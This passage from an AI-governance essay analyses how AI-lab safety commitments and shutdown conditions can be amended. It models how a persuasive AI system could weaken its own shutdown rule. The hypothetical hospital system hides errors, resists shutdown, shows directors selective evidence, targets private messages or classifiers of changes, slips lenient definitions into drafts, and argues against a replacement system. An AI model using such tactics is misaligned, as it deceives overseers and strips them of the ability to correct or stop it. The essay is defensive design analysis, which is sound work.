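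In terms of the inequality above, the expected burden of keeping the promise had grown, while changing it still required a proposal from two executives and a board vote. Karnofsky had foreseen that people would be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also concedes that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

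That impression was reasonable. Anthropic's own summary of the October 2024 version included the phrase "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Karnofsky's account is also accurate, because the commitment firmly restricted what Anthropic could do with models but left the board free to withdraw it. Readers had to check the amendment clause to learn how binding the commitment was, and few people start there when they read a safety policy. A critic can fairly add that Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading. The company counts among the policy's successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months and that such frameworks helped shape early AI laws.

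Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They approved of a franker policy but worried that Anthropic would be judging its own progress.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and some are careless. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic could still choose to pause in such a case.

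Three more versions followed by 8 July, making five in 134 days. Some changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others raised a threshold. Anthropic's trigger for new kinds of biological weapon had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and version 3.3 changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report states that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to report that its models met the threshold. The company explained that the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind, which may be right, and it commits to only modest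 measures at that threshold. Still, a system under review would want this kind of change, because it applied to models already in use and changed the finding without changing the models.

Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research so that it no longer counted cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays level. Such a change can decide the result when a measurement falls close to the threshold, which is a doubling in the speed of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated from the unredacted August report that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

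On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met even the redrawn threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement, and on 12 November the newest entry on the policy page was still the August risk report, so version 3.4 appears to have remained in force. Version 2.1 had required safeguards at a similar threshold, backed by the promise to pause, whereas version 3.4 sets out plans, including complete records of critical AI development, ambitious security research and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

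On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay anyway. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and security. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety"; he also said that no security incident lay behind the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies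 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Defenders of the February rewrite can point to the November delay as proof that a company without a binding promise may still stop. But Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay for itself, and the same executives could end it in January whatever the evidence shows by then. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though it adds that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. A precommitment is meant for times when the people in charge would rather not stop, and in November they wanted to.

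### Amendment clauses in force

Two other texts show how differently companies and lawmakers handle amendment. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the AI laws of California and the European Union. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it.

| | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | When the public learns of it |
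|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the day it takes effect |
| OpenAI | Any of seven officers or bodies, from the Safety Advisory Group to executive leadership | No approver named; the legal department runs the process, and a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board see material changes "for oversight" | Within 30 days, for material changes |
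| California | Left to the company | Left to the company | Within 30 days, for material changes, with a justification |

None of the three clauses requires a supermajority, a waiting period before a change takes effect, or disclosure of whether AI helped draft the change. Anthropic comes closest to giving notice, but it may publish a change on the day it takes effect.

Allowing a company 30 days to publish an amendment would seriously weaken a shutdown condition. Suppose the hospital company had that deadline, and reviewers confirmed a third case on a Monday. The board could raise the threshold that night and publish the new text four weeks later. By then the earliest of the three cases would have dropped out of the 30-day count, so even if objectors got the old rule restored, it would no longer require a shutdown.

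California's law makes it riskier for a developer to break its framework than to rewrite it. A developer must comply with its published framework and may not make materially false statements about its compliance, but only the latest version applies. This could push a reluctant company towards amendment. The duty to publish a justification works against that, because journalists and regulators can examine the company's reasons. The law also requires developers to describe in advance what would lead them to update the framework, so an amendment without any such cause stands out.

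The word "material" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic described its 2025 footnote as a minor revision even though it removed a class of attacker from a security standard. If a company with OpenAI's clause considered a similar change minor, the clause would not require it to show the change to a board or explain it publicly.

A clause protects only the document that contains it. Anthropic meets California's requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI keeps the parts of its Preparedness Framework that go beyond legal requirements outside the Frontier Governance Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. To judge how firm a promise is, a reader has to find out which document contains it and who can change that document.

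### AI help in drafting the rules

A system could influence an amendment without arguing with any director if it helped to write the text. Suppose a policy manager asks the hospital system, or an office assistant that runs on the same model, to tidy up the shutdown condition. The new draft defines a case as "a distinct root cause of one or more omissions". The board reads this as a clarification and approves it in five minutes. But the definition settles that cases are counted by cause, so many errors hidden for one reason count as a single case. This favours a system that hides errors that way, and the board approved it without hearing an argument for leniency.

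There is no public record of an AI system weakening a safety rule in this way, but AI systems have openly worked on documents that concern their own control. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave, including towards human oversight. Its acknowledgements credit several Claude models with commenting on drafts and writing some first-draft text.

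Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives a more detailed example, though it concerns a risk assessment rather than the policy's wording. It includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. It began its review by acknowledging the conflict of interest in a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models, then called the section candid and largely faithful.

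The review also contained three criticisms, which Anthropic published. The first was that one part of the assessment was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, which the assessment relied on, had failed repeatedly. The third was that the company had blacked out an incident that the review ranked among the most informative about the model's alignment, although it could have published a summary. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the first two at greater length.

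These criticisms push towards caution, though one would expect a system seeking lighter treatment to do the opposite. They don't settle the matter, because a few complaints make an endorsement more convincing, and a devious reviewer would know that. The example is useful because Anthropic put the model's contribution in a separate section under the model's name. Readers can therefore decide how much weight to give it, which they could not do if a model had slipped a sentence into the policy itself.

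A company could require people to write the operative words of an amendment themselves (the threshold, the definition of a case, the dates and the amendment clause) and to list any sentence there that began as a model's suggestion. This would tell directors more than a general duty to disclose any AI help. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into its products, a general duty would soon put the same notice on almost every document, and directors would stop reading it. Staff under time pressure may forget to disclose a suggestion, or may not know which model their software uses, so the rule should not rely on their disclosures alone.

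The board can also check a draft by its effects, whoever wrote it. Before a vote, someone applies the old and new wording to each confirmed case in the reviewers' records for the past year, using a copy that the system cannot alter. If the old wording would have required two shutdowns and the new wording none, the directors should learn this before anyone tells them that the change is a clarification.

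## Requiring a supermajority or several parties to approve a change

Even when the directors know what a new wording would have changed, three of the five can adopt it under the example rule. A company can make approval harder by requiring a supermajority, a share of the votes larger than a simple majority, such as four of five. It can also require several parties to agree, such as its own board and the hospital's medical committee.

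A supermajority rule requires persuading more people, but they all sit on the same board, read the same papers and answer to the same shareholders. A separate party can have its own information and interests. The medical committee hears from surgeons when the operating list is wrong, and it loses nothing if the company's profits fall. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (Tsebelis, 2025) describes a case without separate parties. Before 1994 a single political party, the PRI, held the qualified majority that Mexico's constitution required for amendments, so it could change the constitution at will. The chair of a company board whose members all follow the chair has much the same power, whether a change requires three votes or five.

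### Voting sums for a five-member board

Suppose the hospital system persuades each director to support a weaker shutdown condition with probability 0.4. The figure is invented. If the directors make up their minds independently, the chance that exactly *j* of them support the change is

C(5, *j*) × 0.4^*j* × 0.6^(5 − *j*),

where C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* directors out of five. Adding up the cases gives a 32 per cent chance of at least three votes, 9 per cent of at least four, and 1 per cent of all five. On these figures one extra vote removes more than two-thirds of the risk.

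But directors seldom decide independently. Suppose all five rely on the same briefing half the time, so the system persuades either all of them (with probability 0.4) or none. The rest of the time they decide separately, as before. If *P* is the chance of enough votes when they decide separately, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × *P*.

| Votes needed | Directors decide independently | All five move together half the time |
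|---|---|---|
| Three | 32% | 36% |
| Four | 9% | 24% |
| Five | 1% | 21% |

The figures in the right-hand column cannot fall below 20 per cent, because a shared briefing that succeeds wins all five votes. Independent judgment can therefore matter more than the voting threshold. A board that needs only four votes but whose members think separately is more than twice as safe as a unanimous board that shares a briefing half the time. If the company cut shared briefings from half of all votes to a tenth, the four-vote figure would fall from 24 to 12 per cent, a much larger reduction than requiring unanimity would achieve.

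The results also depend on the assumed 0.4 probability of persuading each director. If that probability were 0.6, independent directors would produce four votes 34 per cent of the time, about as often as they produced three votes before. A moderate improvement in the system's skill would therefore roughly cancel the protection gained by requiring a fourth vote. Persuasion experiments have not yet measured this probability for company boards.

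Requiring a second body's approval also helps more when that body judges the change independently. If the medical committee must agree as well, and the system has a 0.4 probability of persuading it regardless of the board's view, the chance of a weaker rule under simple majority falls from 32 to 13 per cent. If, half the time, the committee accepts the board's judgment without checking it, as IndyMac's accountants accepted the regulator's, the chance falls only to 22 per cent.

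A company can help keep its directors' judgments independent by giving them accounts written by different reviewers and asking each director to write down a provisional vote, with reasons, before they meet. It can also make sure they don't all summarise their papers with the same AI assistant. The directors should still talk afterwards, because one of them may have spotted a false figure that the other four believed.

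### A ceiling on honest persuasion

The economic theory of persuasion lets us derive a value to replace the invented 0.4. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both start from a 0.3 probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the result truthfully.

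An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. Of 100 defendants, it points to the 30 who are guilty and to 30 of the 70 who are not. When it points to guilt, the judge therefore believes the probability of guilt is exactly one half, and convicts. The judge convicts 60 people in 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

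Now let the question be whether a proposed change to the shutdown condition is safe. The board starts with a belief of 0.3 that it is, and approves only if its belief reaches some level *t*. Evidence can move this belief up or down, but a board that reasons correctly cannot expect it to move up on average. Weighted by how likely each result is, its later beliefs must average 0.3. Let *a* be the chance of approval. When the board approves, its belief is at least *t*, and when it refuses, its belief is at least zero, so

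0.3 ≥ *a* × *t*, and therefore *a* ≤ 0.3 / *t*.

The board can approve at most 60 per cent of proposals if it requires a belief of 0.5 that a change is safe, 40 per cent if it requires 0.75, and 33 per cent if it requires 0.9. The number of unsafe changes falls faster. Out of 100 proposals, the cleverest persuader gets all 30 safe ones approved, along with 30 unsafe ones at a standard of 0.5, 10 at 0.75 and 3 at 0.9. In this model the company loses no good amendments under a stricter standard, since the persuader wants those approved too. A persuader who could not design such an exact test would lose some of them.

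The ceiling also covers repeated attempts. Even if the system argues for the same change at ten meetings in a row, the chance that the directors' belief ever reaches *t* is still at most 0.3 / *t*, provided they remember what they have learned. But the ceiling applies separately to each proposal. With three unrelated proposals and a standard of 0.9, the chance that the board approves at least one could be as high as 70 per cent.

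The number of votes required does not directly affect the ceiling. If all five directors need a belief of 0.5 and see the same evidence, whatever convinces one convinces them all, and the ceiling stays at 60 per cent even under unanimity. If they instead need 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a simple majority depends on the director who needs 0.7, and the ceiling is 43 per cent. Requiring four votes lowers it to 38 per cent, and requiring all five lowers it to 33 per cent. A supermajority helps here by making approval depend on a more demanding director, so a company gains little from the rule if it has appointed no demanding directors.

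The derivation assumes that the directors know how the persuader chose the evidence and draw the right conclusions from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the persuader settles on a test beforehand and cannot falsify the result, but the ceiling holds without this assumption. They show that a persuader who can't make such a commitment cannot exceed the ceiling with any other form of communication, as long as the listener is rational. In Little's (2023) survey of such models, a rational listener understands the speaker's strategy and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

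Manipulation works by making these assumptions false. If the hospital system shows the directors only the cases where its hidden errors did no harm, and they take these for a fair sample, their belief rises with nothing to offset it. Approval could then reach 100 per cent. People tested by Hackenburg and colleagues hardly noticed when a persuader told them falsehoods, so directors may not discount what they hear by the right amount.

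The system could also lower the directors' standard for approval without changing their beliefs. A director who thinks that wrongly loosening the rule does nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping it should require a probability of at least 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, that loosening it is right. If vivid accounts of cancelled operations convince that director that the two mistakes are equally bad, the standard drops to 0.5 and the ceiling rises from 33 to 60 per cent. Writing the standard into the rule makes this harder, though directors can still misjudge whether the evidence meets it.

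The ceiling may be most useful as a warning sign. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, limited rationality may be the reason. Suppose the directors of many companies say that about three in ten proposals to loosen a shutdown condition are safe, and that they need to be 90 per cent sure a proposal is safe before approving it. If they then approve eight in ten, which is more than the ceiling allows, either something other than evidence is influencing them or the figures they gave aren't the ones they use.

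### Persuading several people at once

A persuader who faces a group can exploit the differences between its members. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example that carries over easily to the hospital. Three directors each represent one department. A proposed change will help one department and hurt the other two, but nobody knows which. It is worth +1.1 to the winner and −1 to each loser, so each director expects to lose 0.3 and would vote no. If everyone knew which department would gain, the other two directors would still vote no.

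Suppose, however, that the persuader commissions a study that reveals only one of the losing departments. Each of the other two directors now has an even chance of being the winner and expects to gain 0.05, so they outvote the third. This happens whichever department the study names, so the change always passes, even though every director loses by it on average. Under a unanimity rule it could never pass, because the three directors' expected gains always add up to −0.9 and at least one must be negative.

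This persuader does not lie, so fact-checking would not help. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that under simple majority rule, a majority of voters never gains from such a persuader's influence and sometimes loses. If the voters would have rejected the proposal without evidence and agree about what counts as good news, a majority will do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. If they would also all vote the same way once they knew the truth, unanimity is best for every voter. Supermajority rules help mainly because a persuader who needs more votes has to run a more revealing test. But when voters' interests differ, these rules may lead the group to reject too many proposals.

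The voters might try to get the same benefit by promising to reject any proposal that comes without a fully revealing test. Alonso and Câmara point out that the voters would break this promise. Once the persuader had run a fairly good test, a majority would prefer to approve, and the minority could hardly prove in court that the test had not been good enough. It is much easier to prove that a proposal got three votes when it needed four. People who prefer a shutdown condition to a sincere intention to be strict rely on the same point.

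All of this assumes that the directors see the same evidence. In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) let the persuader show each voter different evidence in private. Under unanimity, this private evidence gives the persuader no advantage, and adding voters never helps the persuader. But if a change that is good for one voter is good for all, the persuader does as well against the whole group as against its most demanding member alone. Five directors with a veto each then give only as much protection as the strictest of them would alone, and the other four can follow that director's lead.

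The protection can disappear altogether if a change doesn't need a unanimous vote. Suppose it needs four votes out of five. The persuader arranges for all five directors to receive favourable evidence almost every time, whether or not the change is good. On rare occasions, nearly always when the change is good for everybody, one director receives unfavourable evidence instead. Each director knows that their vote matters only if exactly three of the other four vote yes. That suggests the fourth received unfavourable evidence, which nearly always means the change is good, so the director votes yes. All five reason this way, and the change passes almost every time. Bardhi and Guo prove that this strategy works under any rule short of unanimity.

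Few directors reason like that, and the persuader would have to fix the whole scheme in advance. By contrast, Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, finds that a persuader does no better with private messages than with public ones, and may do worse. Bardhi and Guo themselves find that approval is no longer certain if each voter's evidence concerns only that voter's own part of the question. Still, the models give a company a reason to distrust private conversations between directors and anyone promoting a change. Whatever the promoter or the system tells one director should go to all five in writing.

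This seems to conflict with the advice to keep the directors' sources separate, since all five would read the same document. A company can do both by giving every director the promoter's material and having different people check it for each of them.

Both models assume that members study what they receive. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) instead assume that reading the evidence takes effort and that some members would rather say no than make that effort. A persuader can then win over one member who is willing to read and rely on the others to follow, which Caillaud and Tirole call a persuasion cascade. Requiring a second member's approval can therefore make a change easier to pass.

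Suppose half of all possible members would read a dossier and the other half would refuse without opening it, and that the dossier convinces a reader 40 per cent of the time. A single member picked at random approves 20 per cent of the time. Now pick two members, both of whom must agree. The chance that at least one is a reader is 75 per cent, and if a reader's approval is enough to bring the other along, the pair approves 30 per cent of the time. The person who would have refused alone defers to a colleague who has looked. (Bardhi and Guo explain that more voters always hurt the persuader in their own model because studying the evidence there costs nothing.)

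The cascade depends on members having similar interests, so that one member's approval suggests to the other that the change would benefit them too. If their interests are unrelated, the persuader has to convince each of them separately. This favors choosing a second party that wants different things from the board, but different interests are not enough. The hospital's ward managers are independent of the company's shareholders, but they talk to the system every day and dread losing it. A patients' representative or an insurer who pays for surgical mistakes would be a better choice.

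### Whether hard amendment rules work

Constitutions provide the longest record of rules deliberately made hard to change, and researchers disagree about whether harder procedures lead to fewer amendments. In *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, Blake, Cozza and Friesen (2021) list several studies that found they do, including Donald Lutz's 1994 study of eighty-two constitutions, those of the fifty American states and about thirty countries. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All*, analysed 790 past and present constitutions and found that the procedure had no statistically significant effect. "Amendment culture", which they measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, was a better predictor.

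How often a country amended its previous constitution may not reflect its people's attitudes toward amendment. Blake and colleagues note that a country often keeps the old amendment procedure when it adopts a new constitution. If it seldom amended the previous one, the procedure may have been the reason.

Tsebelis thinks that the studies that found no effect looked for the wrong pattern. Very hard procedures prevent amendments, but easy ones only permit them, so amendment rates should vary widely among countries with easy procedures. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* (2025), he tests this on 103 democracies and finds that countries with hard procedures amend their constitutions less often and vary less in how often they do so. His fitted line predicts amendments in about 37 per cent of years for a country near the easy end of his scale, at 0.5, and about 7 per cent for one near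 the hard end, at 1.5. The difference in variation was clearest for important amendments. But researchers' measures of difficulty agree poorly, and his index has a correlation of only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's.

If Tsebelis is right, a company shouldn't be reassured that its board has never used its easy amendment clause. The directors may not have had a reason to use it yet, and a persuasive AI system could give them one.

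Even a procedure that prevents amendments may not prevent change. Blake and colleagues observe that when amending is too difficult, politicians turn to ordinary laws or leave judges to reinterpret the text. *Why Amendment Difficulty Matters* (2023) describes another reason people avoided amendments in the United States before the Civil War. Proposing one implied that the Constitution was defective, a politically hopeless position, so people who wanted wider federal powers used them without amending anything, and much constitutional change went "off-text".

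The mere expectation that nobody will amend a text may affect how people interpret it. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) counts the Sherman Antitrust Act and the Voting Rights Act among the laws that people widely assume cannot be amended, although Congress could change either by ordinary legislation. Likewise, a safety officer who assumes that the board will never find four votes to change a bad rule might feel free to fix it by interpreting it loosely.

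Loose interpretation of a constitution may also make amending it unnecessary. The Law & Liberty essay *Michael Greve on Nonoriginalism, the Constitutional Amendment Process, and Lost Amendments* argues that the United States would probably have adopted an equal rights amendment in the 1970s or 1980s if the Supreme Court had not already read the existing text as protecting women. Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, says the Constitution became effectively unamendable in 1971, and blames political polarisation and the rise of originalism, the doctrine that judges should keep to a text's original meaning. The Law & Liberty essay instead blames judges who departed from that meaning. One country's history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

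For a shutdown condition, both accounts imply that interpretation should be tightened along with amendment. In the earlier invented calculation, making amendment impossible lowers the hospital system's chance of staying on from 0.26 to 0.22. But if the officer then read the rule more leniently because there was no other way to fix it, and the chance of staying on through interpretation rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the total would be 0.27.

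### Deadlock over a faulty rule

The most serious objection to a high threshold is that it also protects mistakes. America's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state's legislature to agree to a change, and *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend* notes that it was never amended. Its opponents eventually bypassed this rule with the present Constitution, which took effect, under its own terms, after nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

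Suppose the example rule has a real fault, such as counting a software bug as concealment, and each director recognises the fault with probability 0.8. The table compares the chance that the board corrects the fault with the chances that a system achieves its aim if it persuades each director with probability 0.4. The directors decide independently.

| Votes needed for any change | System gets a weaker rule | System blocks a stricter rule | Board corrects a real fault |
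|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 32% | 32% | 94% |
| Four | 9% | 66% | 74% |
| Five | 1% | 92% | 33% |

Requiring unanimity nearly rules out weakening the shutdown condition, but it also blocks two out of three needed corrections. Requiring four votes is a more reasonable compromise. Its failures are more tolerable when they leave the shutdown condition too strict than when they leave it too lax, because a needless shutdown ends with an outside review, while a dangerous system that the condition doesn't catch keeps running.

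The middle column shows the bigger problem. A system that wants to avoid shutdown gains from keeping a lax rule as well as from weakening a strict one, and a supermajority requirement makes it easier to keep the lax rule. Suppose two concealed errors have injured patients, and the board proposes to lower the trigger from three cases to two. If changes need four votes, the system has to persuade only two of the five directors to block the proposal. Its chance of doing so is 66 per cent, twice what it would be under a simple majority.

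### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

The obvious remedy is to set different thresholds for the two directions, for instance three votes to tighten the condition and four to loosen it. On the same figures, the system gets a weaker rule 9 per cent of the time and blocks a stricter one 32 per cent of the time. Alonso and Câmara's analysis supports this. They note that voters can set a separate threshold for each recurring issue when they know which way the persuader leans, and that jurors facing prosecutors who want convictions do better with a higher threshold.

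A company could go further and let two directors tighten the rule, so that the system would have to persuade four directors to prevent a change. But after one bad week, two nervous directors could lower the trigger to a single case and switch off a useful system, and it would take four votes to undo that.

Even with a three-vote rule, each alarm can make the shutdown condition a little stricter, and a later board can't easily reverse the change because loosening takes more votes than tightening. The company could limit this by treating the last text that four directors approved as a baseline. Three directors could make the condition stricter than the baseline or return it to the baseline, but loosening it further would take four. An emergency measure would then take no more votes to remove than to adopt. A system could try to get the measure removed too early, but success would only restore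 a rule that four directors had once thought sufficient.

Unequal thresholds also rest on the assumption that the system will always argue for a looser rule, but it might argue for a stricter rule for another system. If the company is thinking of replacing the hospital system, that system could argue that any scheduling program in its first year should be shut down after one concealed error. Three directors might well agree, and the replacement would rarely last beyond its first month. Migliarini and colleagues found that many models opposed a better replacement when they answered as the system in use. A change should therefore count as tightening only if it also applies to the system now running.

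Someone also has to decide which changes tighten the rule. Suppose the board wants to replace "three cases in 30 days" with "four cases in 90 days". A system that hides one error every 20 days never breaks the old rule, because no 30-day period contains more than two, but it breaks the new one. A system that hides three errors in one afternoon and then stops breaks only the old one. Supporters and opponents can therefore honestly disagree about whether the change tightens or loosens the rule.

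A strict test would settle such cases. A change counts as tightening only if the new text requires a shutdown whenever the old text did, at least as soon and for at least as long. Any other change counts as loosening and needs four votes. The 90-day rule fails this test because of the three errors in one afternoon. Three directors could still add it alongside the old rule, because the two rules together are at least as strict as the old one alone. They would need a fourth vote only to remove the old rule.

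It is easier to judge whether a change loosens a shutdown rule when the change is to a number than when it is to the wording. Replacing "hiding errors" with "knowingly hiding errors" plainly loosens the rule. Most people would say that replacing "hiding" with "failing to report" makes it stricter, but the new wording may not cover an error that the system reported where no operator would look. A change can also loosen the rule without touching its text. If the company halves the number of reviewers, they will probably confirm fewer cases.

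A persuasive system could therefore target whoever classifies the changes. It would be dangerous to let a single director's objection classify a change as a loosening, because a system that had persuaded two directors could have one of them object and both vote no. Its chance of blocking a stricter rule would again be 66 per cent. The objector should instead have to name a set of findings for which the old text required a shutdown and the new one does not. If no such example exists, the objection fails. If the directors disagree about whether the example is valid, someone outside the company could decide from the two texts alone, without knowing which system is running or how close it is to its third case.

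## Waiting periods and amendments that expire

A director who votes on a weaker shutdown condition an hour after hearing the case for it might vote differently a month later. A cooling-off period is a compulsory wait between proposing or adopting a change and its taking effect. It guards against changes people make while an argument is still fresh. Under a sunset on amendment, every amendment lapses after a set time and the earlier text returns unless the board adopts the amendment again. This guards against a mistaken change that stays in force only because nobody gets round to reversing it.

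A cooling-off period works partly because persuasion wears off, so its value depends on how fast that happens.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their experiments. Of these, 2,782 rated the same British policy positions again, five to ten months after their conversations and usually about ten. The AI models' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. By then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

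Other studies measured the effects again after a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. The conversations raised support for that candidate by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

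These figures suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly. If it shrank by the same proportion every month, an effect that was at 40 per cent of its original size after one month would be at about a ten-thousandth after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh remained. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and people, but it implies that the first month of a waiting period removes more of the effect than the next nine combined.

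Sometimes the effect fades even faster. In an experiment reported in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes, some with a bot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy and the rest with one that talked about cats and dogs. Afterwards, the first group felt warmer towards Republicans than the second did, but most of the difference had gone within a week.

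Several studies, however, found little or no decay. In the best known, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered their belief by about 20 per cent. The paper, as quoted by Nieman Lab, reports that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". In 2026 the journal *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gives much the same results, and *Science* was still evaluating those results. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk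 conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the findings in two experiments.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports a similar result for common misconceptions. Two months after an AI dialogue corrected a misconception, participants rated their belief in it about 20 points lower than people who had chatted with an AI about something else. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports no detectable decay in the effect over two weeks among 400 people, but its chatbot taught participants to recognise the limits of their own knowledge rather than arguing for a position.

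*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a small study, reports the result closest to an overseer's work. The researchers asked 53 people in Hong Kong to judge misconduct, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to change their judgments without disclosing this. When it argued for leniency, the average rating of how wrong the act was fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale. Two weeks later the average was 7.0, a difference from 7.1 that was not statistically significant. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they had probably not noticed its influence. A safety officer who had come to see hidden errors as less serious in this way would not know that their judgment had changed and needed to recover.

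The effects may have lasted partly because of what the conversations were about. When an AI corrects a misconception, it gives people evidence on a question of fact, and few of them will hear a rebuttal afterwards. On a disputed policy, they hear the other side all the time. If this is right, a waiting period would do more against the argument that a threshold of three cases is too strict than against the claim that two of the three cases were logging faults. A director who accepts a false factual claim like that one may still believe it a year later if nobody corrects it. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research showing that people hold on to a new opinion longer when they have thought it through, so a director who thinks carefully might recover more slowly than a careless one.

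A shrinking effect also doesn't always mean that the persuaded have changed their minds back. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that the difference between two groups can shrink because the comparison group has moved. This probably doesn't explain the fall across ten separate British policies, but it could easily happen on a board. If one director talks to the hospital system and then wins over the other four, the gap between that director and the rest disappears, and all five now favour the weaker rule.

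### A vote now and a vote later

Suppose a director's support for raising the threshold from three cases to five is 45 out of 100, and the director votes yes if it is above 50. The hospital system then shifts the director's support by 12.9 points, the average for the re-contacted participants.

| When the director votes | Points left | Director's support | Vote | Starting support from which a director would vote yes |
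|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | 12.9 | 57.9 | Yes | Above 37.1 |
| After a month, with 40 per cent left | 5.2 | 50.2 | Yes | Above 44.8 |
| After about ten months | 1.9 | 46.9 | No | Above 48.1 |

After a month the director still narrowly votes yes. After ten months the director votes no, even at the top of the confidence interval, where 3.3 points of the gain remain and support is 48.3. The last column shows how the wait affects a whole board. If the vote is held the same day, the system can win over anyone whose support starts between 37 and 50. After a month it keeps only those who started above 44.8, and after ten months only those who started just below 50.

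If a seventh of the average effect remains, everyone may have kept a seventh of it, or one person in seven may have kept all of it and the others none. In the second case, the director at 45 would still have about a one in seven chance of voting yes after ten months. The experiments also measured opinions that people had nothing to lose by changing. A director who has defended a proposal in front of colleagues may hold on to it for longer.

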